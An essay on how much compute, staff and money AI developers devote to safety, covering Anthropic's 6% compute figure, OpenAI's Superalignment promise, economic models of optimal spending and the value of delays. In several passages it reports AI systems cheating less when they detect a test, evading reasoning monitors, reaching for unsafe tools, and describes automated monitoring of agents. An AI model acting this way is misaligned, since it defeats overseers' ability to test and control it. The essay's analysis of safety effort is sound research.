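China produces a lot of safety research, but the available counts provide little information about the companies that build its leading models. Stanford HAI counted 812 responsible-AI papers by researchers in China at six conferences in 2025, up from 322 in 2024, and 394 from the United States, down from 788. The US count halved while the overall total grew by 19%. Stanford HAI considers the reversal consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. But such an abrupt change could also come from how the index assigns papers to countries, so it needs checking before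 anyone relies on it.

The best figures for companies are older and come from ETO's *AI safety* page, which counts English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024. It lists 363 from Google, 162 from Tencent, 125 from Alibaba, 124 from Meta and 76 from Baidu. DeepSeek and Moonshot are not among the ten most prolific companies, though a six-year total favours older and larger ones. The counts exclude papers published only in Chinese and do not measure what share of each company's research is about safety.

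*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI risks in the six months before May 2024. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of them.

### Which way the biases push

Safety's share of AI papers is most useful for tracking how researchers' interests change, and much less useful for measuring how hard frontier AI developers work on safety. Universities and colleges produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and industry produced 11.5%, but Stanford HAI attributes more than 90% of the notable models of 2025 to industry.

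| Source of bias | Effect on the measured safety share |
| --- | --- |
| Companies keep capability research private | Too high, especially at frontier developers |
| Safety researchers publish outside conferences | Too low in conference counts |
| Papers with only a loose link to serious risks count in full | Too high |
| The definition leaves out fairness, reliability or false information | Lower than under a broad definition |
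| A paper explains its safety purpose only in the main text | Too low |
| Researchers describe existing work as safety because the subject is popular | Too high, and growth looks too fast |
| A company also publishes unrelated science | Too low as a measure of its work on frontier models |

Every paper also counts the same, whether one student wrote it in a few months or a large team spent years on it. If capability projects typically need more staff and compute, safety's share of papers will be higher than its share of resources.

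Secrecy about capability research is probably the largest of these biases for frontier developers, so their published safety share is more likely to be too high than too low. Universities publish most of what they do, so their share could be off in either direction. Finke suggests counting preprints and weighting them by the number of authors, which would fix some of the problems but still leave out unpublished capability research.

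## How much staff, money and computing power go to safety?

In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety. This is probably the most direct public figure for how a frontier developer divides its resources. The evidence for the rest of the field is older, less precise or missing. Safety seems to get a small share of resources, but nobody can yet rank the companies by how much they devote to it.

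### How Anthropic arrived at 6%

The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post that also covers how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic tracks compute because it shows where a developer is focusing and outsiders could check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Compute is easier to check than staff time because computer records can show which jobs ran on which chips, while few researchers log their hours on safety.

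The sample ran from 13 to 20 July, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, says Anthropic counted projects that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Anthropic also left out the compute used to run safety classifiers, which screen a model's use for signs of misuse. Both choices lower the figure, so Anthropic calls it conservative.

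Safety received 6% of research compute, so almost 16 units went to other work for every unit that went to safety. Some of that other work served both safety and capability, so the ratio overstates how much compute went purely to capability.

Safety work used about 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out itself. Such research must have used no more than about half of Anthropic's research compute, because otherwise its safety work alone would have exceeded safety's 6% share of the total. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining research compute was 4%. Large training runs may explain much of the difference, because they take a great deal of compute and Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs much less.

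Training runs also make a single week's figures hard to interpret. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute a week, 6 of them for safety, and then starts a training run that needs another 100 a week. Safety's share falls to 3%, although the safety researchers are doing the same work as before.

The sample week ended the day before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so the data can't show whether Anthropic shifted resources in response. Anthropic will publish the measurements regularly, which should reveal trends, and wants its embedded evaluators to monitor them. It expects the numbers to change if companies coordinate on pacing.

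Even a perfect measure of compute would miss some safety effort. Anthropic acknowledges that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. A researcher who spends a month finding a flaw in a safety argument may use almost no compute.

### What 6% might be worth

Anthropic's draft prospectus for its share sale gave no figure for spending on safety research, according to a Reuters review reported by The Indian Express. Roughly 80 of the draft's 261 pages of main text covered risk factors. Anthropic said in the draft that the returns on safety investment were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks the public version plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices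 for safety.

The accounts do allow a rough estimate. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks the bill down as follows:

| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
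| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

If 6% of the last item went to safety, that share came to about $360 million over the six months, or $14 million a week. This was 4% of total compute spending and about 2% of revenue.

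This estimate could easily be far off. It applies a share from July to spending from January to June, and "internal use" may include work unrelated to research. It also leaves out salaries and safety classifiers, which could add a lot.

Safety compute also has a high opportunity cost. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, and every dollar it spent serving them in the first half of 2026 brought in almost $7 of revenue. A manager who gives chips to a safety team may therefore be giving up sales as well as capability research.

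The share of a company's spending that goes to safety can fall while the amount grows. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year. If safety's share had fallen from 10% to 6%, spending on safety compute would still have tripled, from $120 million to about $360 million. The share is useful for judging whether safety is keeping pace with capability, and the amount for judging how much safety research is getting done.

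Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated public purpose, but this duty does not set how much they must spend on safety.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI once promised a much larger share. In July 2023 it said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured so far to solving the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to do the work.

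OpenAI promised safety work a fifth of the compute it had secured "to date", meaning by mid-2023, so the promise did not cover compute it secured later. If the company's compute grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. It was also unclear whether OpenAI meant a fifth of the mid-2023 compute in each of four years or a fifth spread over the whole period. The first would be four times as much.

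OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when Sutskever and Leike both left. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had been a lower priority than products. Later that month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

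That summer, after questions from US senators, Sam Altman described the commitment differently, saying OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This version is more demanding in one way, because the amount grows with the company, but it is also easier to meet, because "safety efforts" could include product testing and content filters as well as research on superintelligence.

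Leike said publicly that the Superalignment team was short of computing power, and Fortune's sources agreed, so the evidence for this is good. Whether OpenAI kept its broader promise depends almost entirely on what it counts as safety.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it would begin publishing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and it released six such cases, according to Soni. These reports should help outsiders judge how well OpenAI's safety work is going, but they don't measure how much safety work it does.

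### Counting people

Headcounts are an alternative to compute, but they also have problems. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred at most. Olson also describes investment in safety roles as looking like a rounding error compared with spending on more powerful systems.

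A few hundred safety staff is plausible, but headcount is a poor guide to safety spending because the industry spends so much on chips. In 2025, compute and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses.

Counting safety staff by job title can also mislead. Suppose a company has 50 full-time safety researchers and 400 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety. Counting by title gives 50 people, but the hours spent on safety are equivalent to 90 full-time staff. Titles could instead lead to an overcount if people with "safety" in their titles mostly handle customer complaints or make the product more reliable.

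An older count of safety staff at OpenAI has a clearer source. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company earlier that year, told Fortune that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term risks of highly capable AI, and that departures had cut that to about 16. This was one former employee's estimate. It leaves out people who worked on misuse or product safety, and it is too old to describe OpenAI today.

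Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi, who cites the company's prospectus. If even 5% of them worked on safety, that would be about 265 people.

Headcounts will become a less informative measure of safety effort as AI does more of the work. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, nearly six for every employee. A small safety team that directs many agents could get more done than a large team without them.

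Counting safety staff would leave out nearly all of the checking that Anthropic does on its own agents, because most of it is automated. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August. An automated system checked each action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. A second system reviews completed actions and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people look at about 50 of the most urgent. Whether 50 human reviews a week are enough depends on how rarely the automated systems overlook something serious.

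### The other developers

Anthropic has suggested that other companies publish similar measurements. Until they do, nobody can compare Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers on this measure, or say whether 6% is high or low for the industry. A reliable comparison would also need a common method and independent verification, which IT之家 notes the companies lack.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies by grading them on a set of indicators with the help of an independent review panel, but you can't work out from a grade how much staff or compute a company devotes to safety. A company might improve its grade at little cost by writing a good policy, while an expensive research project that it keeps secret might not improve the grade at all.

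Company size also matters when comparing safety shares, because a large company with a low share could still run bigger safety experiments than a small one with a high share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. By May 2026 the world total was equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. One percent of OpenAI's compute was therefore probably equivalent to well over 10,000 H100s, far more than most universities have.

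### Effort outside the companies

The wider field is small by comparison. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* added up staff estimates for each organisation and found the equivalent of about 600 full-time people in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as governance. Together they would equal about a fifth of Anthropic's workforce in September 2026. The field has probably grown since, and the estimate will miss some people who do relevant work outside known safety organisations.

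Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of published safety research, planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research in a single funding round in early 2025. Anthropic's safety compute for half a year may have cost nine times as much. But philanthropic money can fund a lot of research that needs people more than chips. At $200,000 each, $40 million would pay 200 researchers for a year.

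Governments also pay for some of this work. In 2023 Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2025 the institute announced a separate £15 million project to fund alignment research. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute's American counterpart in the 2024 budget. These sums cover different periods and purposes, so they don't measure each government's annual spending, and more recent budgets may be quite different.

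### Why the definition can change the answer several times over

Most people would agree that research on detecting deceptive models is safety work. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is harder to classify, because it can prevent accidents but also makes the model more useful and easier to sell.

Suppose a company uses 6% of its research compute for projects that serve only safety, 14% to make its product honest and well behaved, and 80% to make it more capable. Safety's share is 6% if the middle group counts as capability work, 13% if the company splits it evenly, and 20% if it all counts as safety. The company could more than triple its published share just by reclassifying the middle group, without changing how it uses any of its compute.

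In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing jobs, sort them into capability and non-capability work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Each report would also describe a random sample of the projects the company classed as non-capability work.

In their invented example, 64% of compute goes to capability research, 4% to other research, 4% to safeguard classifiers and 21% to serving customers, while 7% sits idle. If all the other research is safety work, the same company can truthfully report any of these shares:

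| What it counts as safety | What it divides by | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research only | All compute | 4% |
| Research only | Research compute | 6% |
| Research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Research and classifiers | Research and classifier compute | 11% |

Dean and Larsen also use a stricter definition of safety work than Anthropic seems to. They count work as capability if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also helps safety. According to Soni, Anthropic counted work as capability when it served both aims equally, so a project that mostly helped safety could still count as safety. Anthropic's 6% might therefore be lower under Dean and Larsen's rule.

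Their strictness makes sense because they want to limit capability research, and a company facing such a limit would be tempted to relabel its projects. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would likewise rather count too much as capability work than too little. They point out that the simplest rule would class everything an AI company does as capability work, but they reject it, partly because they think companies should be free to use their remaining compute for safety.

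Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This makes sense if the aim is to slow progress by restricting compute, but as a measure of safety effort it would leave out much of the safety research that depends mainly on people.

Auditing has a similar problem. Dean and Larsen think robust audits could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to get around the rules. That would be accurate enough to confirm that capability research had fallen from 66% of compute to 20%, as in their example. But if they mean six percentage points, the error would be as large as Anthropic's safety share.

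### The figures side by side

| Organisation | Measure | Value | Date | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Safety's share of research compute | About 6% | July 2026 | Fairly good for one week, but the company's own count |
| Anthropic | Safety's share of compute in research done by AI | About 12% | July 2026 | Same |
| Anthropic | Cost of safety compute | About $360 million in six months | First half of 2026 | Low, since it combines figures from different periods |
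| OpenAI | Compute promised to the Superalignment team | 20% of what it had secured | July 2023 | Good evidence of the promise, and good evidence that the team went short |
| OpenAI | Staff working on long-term risks | About 16, down from about 30 | August 2024 | Low, since it is one former employee's estimate |
| AI companies | People focused on safety | A few hundred at most | March 2026 | Low, since Olson calls it a rough estimate |
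| Safety field | Full-time equivalent staff | About 1,100 | 2025 | Moderate, but probably too low for 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy | One round of technical safety grants | About $40 million planned | Early 2025 | Good for that round, but not an annual total |
| UK AI Security Institute | Initial funding | £100 million | 2023 | Good, but old |

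## How much safety work would be enough?

Nobody knows how much safety work would be enough, because nobody has measured how much a given amount of it reduces the risk. A company that spends a small share of its research compute on safety is therefore not necessarily neglecting it, since 6% may be plenty if AI is easy to make safe, and even 60% may be too little if it is very hard. People have tried to set a target by estimating what lower risk is worth, by fixing a minimum share of the budget, or by letting a developer proceed only once it meets certain safety conditions. Current spending is so small that a large increase would probably be worth the money, but nobody can tell from a budget whether a particular model is safe.

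### What lower risk is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) treats extinction from AI like any other risk of death. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth 1% of that, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $86,000).

That is the value of removing the whole risk for certain. To work out how much to spend, Jones also needs to know how much risk the money removes. At the best level of spending, another dollar for safety does as much good as another dollar of consumption, which gives this formula:

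s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which that risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life divided by a year's consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so V is about 180. With a 1% risk and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, and Jones concludes that it could be worth spending at least 1.8% of GDP on safety.

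In the fuller model, η changes with the amount spent. Jones's main case has a one-time 1% risk after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

This looks too high by Jones's own reasoning. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $136,000 per person, while removing a third of a percentage point of risk is worth only about $33,000. The cause seems to be mismatched units. V counts years of consumption, so the formula gives total spending as a share of one year's income, but Jones applies that share to every year of the decade. With the units matched, 1.8% becomes 0.18% a year for ten years, and Jones's results for a 1% risk apply to a 10% risk instead.

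### Why effectiveness decides the answer

The table gives the best yearly spending in Jones's model with the units matched. The last column has the same percentages Jones published for a 1% risk.

| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 0% | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| 80% | 0% | 8.8% | 12.5% |

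At a 10% risk, the best amount to spend first rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. It is small when spending barely reduces the risk, and also when a little money is enough to reduce it greatly. The higher risks are plausible. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

Nobody knows which row is right, and spending a year's GDP to find out isn't feasible. Even the 50% row is a pessimistic estimate for the first few projects, since it implies that spending $310 billion, or 1% of US GDP, would remove less than 1% of the removable risk. People usually do the cheapest and most promising work first, so early spending could achieve far more.

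A simpler test doesn't require the model. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $8,600 per person and would be worthwhile if it cut a 1% risk to about 0.91% or less. That seems achievable to me, but there is no good evidence either way.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with widely varying inputs. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, mostly where a low risk coincided with ineffective spending. The unit problem inflates the average. The one-third figure depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that safety spending is useless.

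Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that society should be willing to spend a lot. Even at the very low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, they find it should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk completely. They call the current underinvestment colossal. Because their figure is for complete removal, it is an upper limit on sensible spending, and it doesn't show how much the money could actually reduce the risk.

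None of this requires much concern for the distant future. Jones's main case gives future generations no value. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending to reduce catastrophic risks.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes that misaligned superintelligence will harm people and does not ask what incentives it would have. This is a fair reason to use a lower estimate of the risk from misalignment, but Jones also counts the risk that people will use AI to build weapons such as engineered viruses.

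Even 0.18% of US GDP is about $56 billion a year, roughly three times Anthropic's annual compute spending at its early 2026 rate. Society could therefore be spending far too little on safety even if every developer devoted a large share of its resources to it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount is far above current spending and suggested that a tax on AI chips could pay for safety research. A tax makes sense because a company that causes a catastrophe bears only a small part of the harm.

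### A third of the budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argue that companies can't solve safety problems just by training bigger models, and that the problems probably won't disappear as AI improves. Researchers have done comparatively little work on many of them, so more effort may bring progress. They also argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early.

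These are good reasons to spend more, but they don't explain why the share should be a third rather than a quarter or a half. Besides alignment and interpretability, the third also includes reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. Anthropic's 6% figure is based on a narrower definition and measures compute instead of money, so it can't be used to tell how far the company is from a third.

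Suppose a company has a safety share of 6% by this definition. It could raise that share to a third by increasing its safety work almost eightfold and keeping its other research the same. If its budget were fixed, it could move 29% of its other research into safety. It could also reach a third by relabeling that 29% as safety work, without changing the research itself.

The main objection to a ratio of safety to capability work is that projects serving both purposes are easy to relabel as safety. A ratio also rewards expensive safety projects over cheap ones that work just as well.

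A fixed share still has advantages. A company can adopt it before anyone knows how effective safety research is, and the safety budget grows with the company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) provides some theoretical support for fixed shares. It models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, a regulator that commits to constant shares in advance does almost as well as one that already knows how safety research works, as long as safety research doesn't also advance capability.

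I would treat a third as a rough minimum share for safety work, broadly defined, with outsiders checking what gets labeled as safety. Meeting that minimum is weak evidence about whether a company's next model is safe to train.

### Conditions instead of shares

Under a standard based on results, a developer could continue if it could contain its model and would have to stop if it couldn't, whether it spent 3% or 40% of its money on safety.

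OpenAI's stricter requirements in 2026 are the clearest example. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and allows no live internet access. Once staff or customers use the model more freely, safety depends more on its alignment.

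OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would also require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. According to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, the training team replies, and senior reviewers then decide, each with the power to veto the run.

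The time and compute that safety work takes depend on what is needed to meet the conditions. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the workloads met the requirements, however long that took. OpenAI's September halt to training and evaluating its most capable models lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the compute for running models) that it covers. A company could hardly have worked out that figure in advance and put it in a spending target.

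According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the shelved model sometimes reached for outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. A company can meet any target ratio of safety to capability spending and still produce a model that does this.

A standard based on results depends on reliable tests, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. A company may also pass its own model because of commercial pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

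Bengio and colleagues propose that governments set the risk limits and hire experts to assess the safety cases, with the burden of proof on developers. OpenAI now wants shared standards too, and complains that it has to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar ones. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main condition would be that people can still monitor the models.

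I think conditions are better for deciding whether to train or release a model, because they concern the model itself. But they work badly for setting a research budget, because a developer that waits until it fails a test before funding the necessary research may have to stop for years.

### Why more money may not buy much more safety

Safety research has too few researchers to use a very large budget quickly. 1% of US GDP would pay for about 1.5 million people at $200,000 each, more than a thousand times as many as worked in the field outside the AI companies in 2025. If funding doubled but the number of capable researchers rose by only 10%, spending per researcher would rise by 82%, and much of the money could go into higher pay. AI systems that do research may ease this shortage.

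Some work also has to happen in order. Suppose a 24-month project includes 9 months of steps that nobody can speed up and 15 months of work that people can share out. With ten times the staff it takes 10.5 months, and with a hundred times it still takes just over 9. Spending more at the end therefore can't fully make up for starting late. Gan's model likewise favours using more of the safety compute early, when the resulting knowledge can reduce risk at every later stage.

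Nobody is sure which research directions will succeed. Bengio and colleagues think some problems need breakthroughs, and they don't know whether technical work can solve them in time. This uncertainty is a reason to fund many approaches. If ten projects each had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one succeeded. That chance would be lower if the projects shared an assumption, such as that models will keep writing out their reasoning in a form people can read.

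Gan's model starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These results depend on assumed numbers and are not forecasts, but they show that a large increase in safety compute can be well worth making and still leave a lot of danger.

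Besides funding research, companies can pay for more monitoring and better isolation, and governments can stockpile protective equipment. Society can also accept a longer wait for the benefits of AI. Jones's comparison with COVID-19 is relevant here because the roughly 4% of GDP that the United States "spent" on the pandemic was mostly lost economic activity. A shortage of safety researchers would limit what a bigger research budget could achieve, but a country could still accept a delay.

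### Safety research that also raises capability

Some safety work makes models more capable. For example, OpenAI's guidelines call for AI agents to find and repair flawed training tasks so that models can't earn rewards by cheating. A model that can't cheat has to learn the real skill, so the repair also makes it more useful.

Safety work that also speeds up dangerous capabilities helps overall only if the safety gain is larger. For example, a project that achieves six months' worth of safety progress but brings dangerous capabilities forward by two months produces a net gain of four months. If it brought them forward by eight months, there would be a net loss of two months.

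The overlap between safety and capability work also weakens the case for reserving a fixed share for safety. In Gan's model, committing to a share before anyone knows how safety research works is riskier when that research also advances capability, because the regulator can't predict how much will be lost by following the rule.

Avoiding all safety research that also makes models more useful would be a mistake. A model that is honest about what it has done, for example, is both safer and more useful. But companies already have a commercial reason to fund this research, so extra safety money will probably achieve more where that reason is weak. Studying deliberately misaligned models, for instance, does little to improve a product, and few researchers publish on it.

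## What would extra time be used for?

Extra time would mostly go to alignment and interpretability research, longer testing, more careful operations and public debate. The value of an extra month depends on when it comes, because AI systems are taking over some of the research. It also depends on whether people can tell when the AI systems' research is good.

When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei's question was always what they would do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He thought slowing down to fix their alignment was like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He finds today's models far more informative, and believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something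 going seriously wrong. His earlier essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* took a quite different view of the pace of AI, calling progress inexorable and comparing it to a bus that people can steer but not stop.

Amodei is only partly right about 2023. The pause letter proposed using its six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, and to speed up work on government oversight. Neither task needed more capable models. His argument is stronger for alignment experiments, since no 2023 model could have broken into a company to steal the answers to a test. But he doesn't estimate how far the risk would fall or how much of the work a year would cover.

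### Is time what the work lacks?

According to The Indian Express, Amodei wants companies to use the extra time to run their operations better, align their models, understand what happens inside them, and test them for longer. He also wants the public to have more time to deliberate.

Companies probably need extra time least for improving their operations. They can often fix a badly configured test environment in days, and OpenAI's September halt lasted only 11 days. They are mainly short of staff and management attention. Better operations may also not be enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks of far more powerful systems very small.

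AI agents can now find ways to reduce some well-understood alignment failures within hours. For harder failures, researchers lack a reliable way to judge whether a fix has worked. The UK AI Security Institute is looking for ways to reward the right behaviour when people can't efficiently judge it, and is particularly concerned about AI systems that do AI research. Extra time would help only if researchers used it to find such a method.

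Interpretability researchers would gain more directly from a slower pace. A tool that works on one model may fail on the next, so a longer gap between models gives them a better chance to understand each one before its developer replaces it. They also need new ideas, and nobody knows how long those will take.

Some testing also needs time, because certain failures appear only after an agent has worked for days. But more time won't stop models from recognising tests. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The study took a few days and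 used a single task. If the result holds up, running the same tests for twice as long would mostly produce more evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

Public deliberation is most clearly short of time, because voters and legislatures won't speed up along with AI. They also need to know what is happening, so an extra year would do little to help them if companies kept their results secret.

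### When is a month worth most?

A simple model helps with the question of timing. Let r(t) be the rate of safety research at time t, where 1 is the rate that today's researchers could manage without AI. If a critical capability arrives at time T, the safety progress before then is

S = ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt

which means adding up the work done in each month. Suppose T is 18 months away and AI tools raise the rate in two steps. The numbers are invented:

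| Stage | Length | Rate per month | Work done | Extra work from a three-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before automation of AI research | 6 months | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| During automation | 6 months | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Just before superintelligence | 6 months | 10 | 60 | 30 |

With no delay, researchers do 84 units of work. A three-month delay raises that to 87 if it comes early and 114 if it comes late, so the late delay adds ten times as much work.

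This result assumes that a delay also stops the tools for safety research from improving. If companies held back general capability but kept improving those tools on the original schedule, an early delay would be worth as much as a late one. Either way, the critical capability would arrive three months later, and researchers would have the best tools for those three months.

The model also treats all the late work as sound. Suppose instead that only a fraction p of it is sound, that people accept all of it, and that each wrong result does as much harm as k sound results do good. A wrong result could do a lot of harm by persuading a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. A late month is then worth 10 × (p − k(1 − p)):

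| Share of late work that is sound | Value of a late month if k = 1 | Value of a late month if k = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 8 | 6 |
| 80% | 6 | 2 |
| 70% | 4 | −2 |
| 60% | 2 | −6 |

If people can still check the work done during automation, a month in that stage is worth 3. With k = 3, a late month is worth less than that if only 80% of the work is sound, and at 70% it makes everyone less safe.

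A company that knew its newest models were unreliable could go back to the older ones, so a late month would still be worth at least 3. The conclusion therefore reverses only if people trust the late models when they shouldn't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could happen even if no model sabotages anything. Many alignment tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so both people and agents could miss the same systematic errors and end up confident in a model that isn't aligned. Failing to find any solution would be less dangerous, because everyone would know that the problem was still unsolved.

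There are some signs that models will become harder to trust as they improve. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI tests in which GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

The value of a late delay also depends on how likely it is to happen. If there is only a one-in-four chance that companies will stop at that point, the expected gain falls from 30 to 7.5, which is less than the 9 from a delay during automation that is certain to happen.

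### AI agents that do alignment research

The model depends on AI speeding up safety research, and there is now good evidence that it can do so for one kind of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems in small open models. These included deception, hallucination, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals.

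For each problem, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results and built on each other's code. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

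The score on each test was the fraction of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that training closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. This made it hard to score well by overfitting to a single test.

The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In longer simulated conversations, the trained models behaved better on almost every problem. One of the original models was a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, from 2024. Very small models can therefore be more useful for alignment research than Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies, at least for failures that show up in short answers.

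For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven. Running five agents for that long would cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the chips for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

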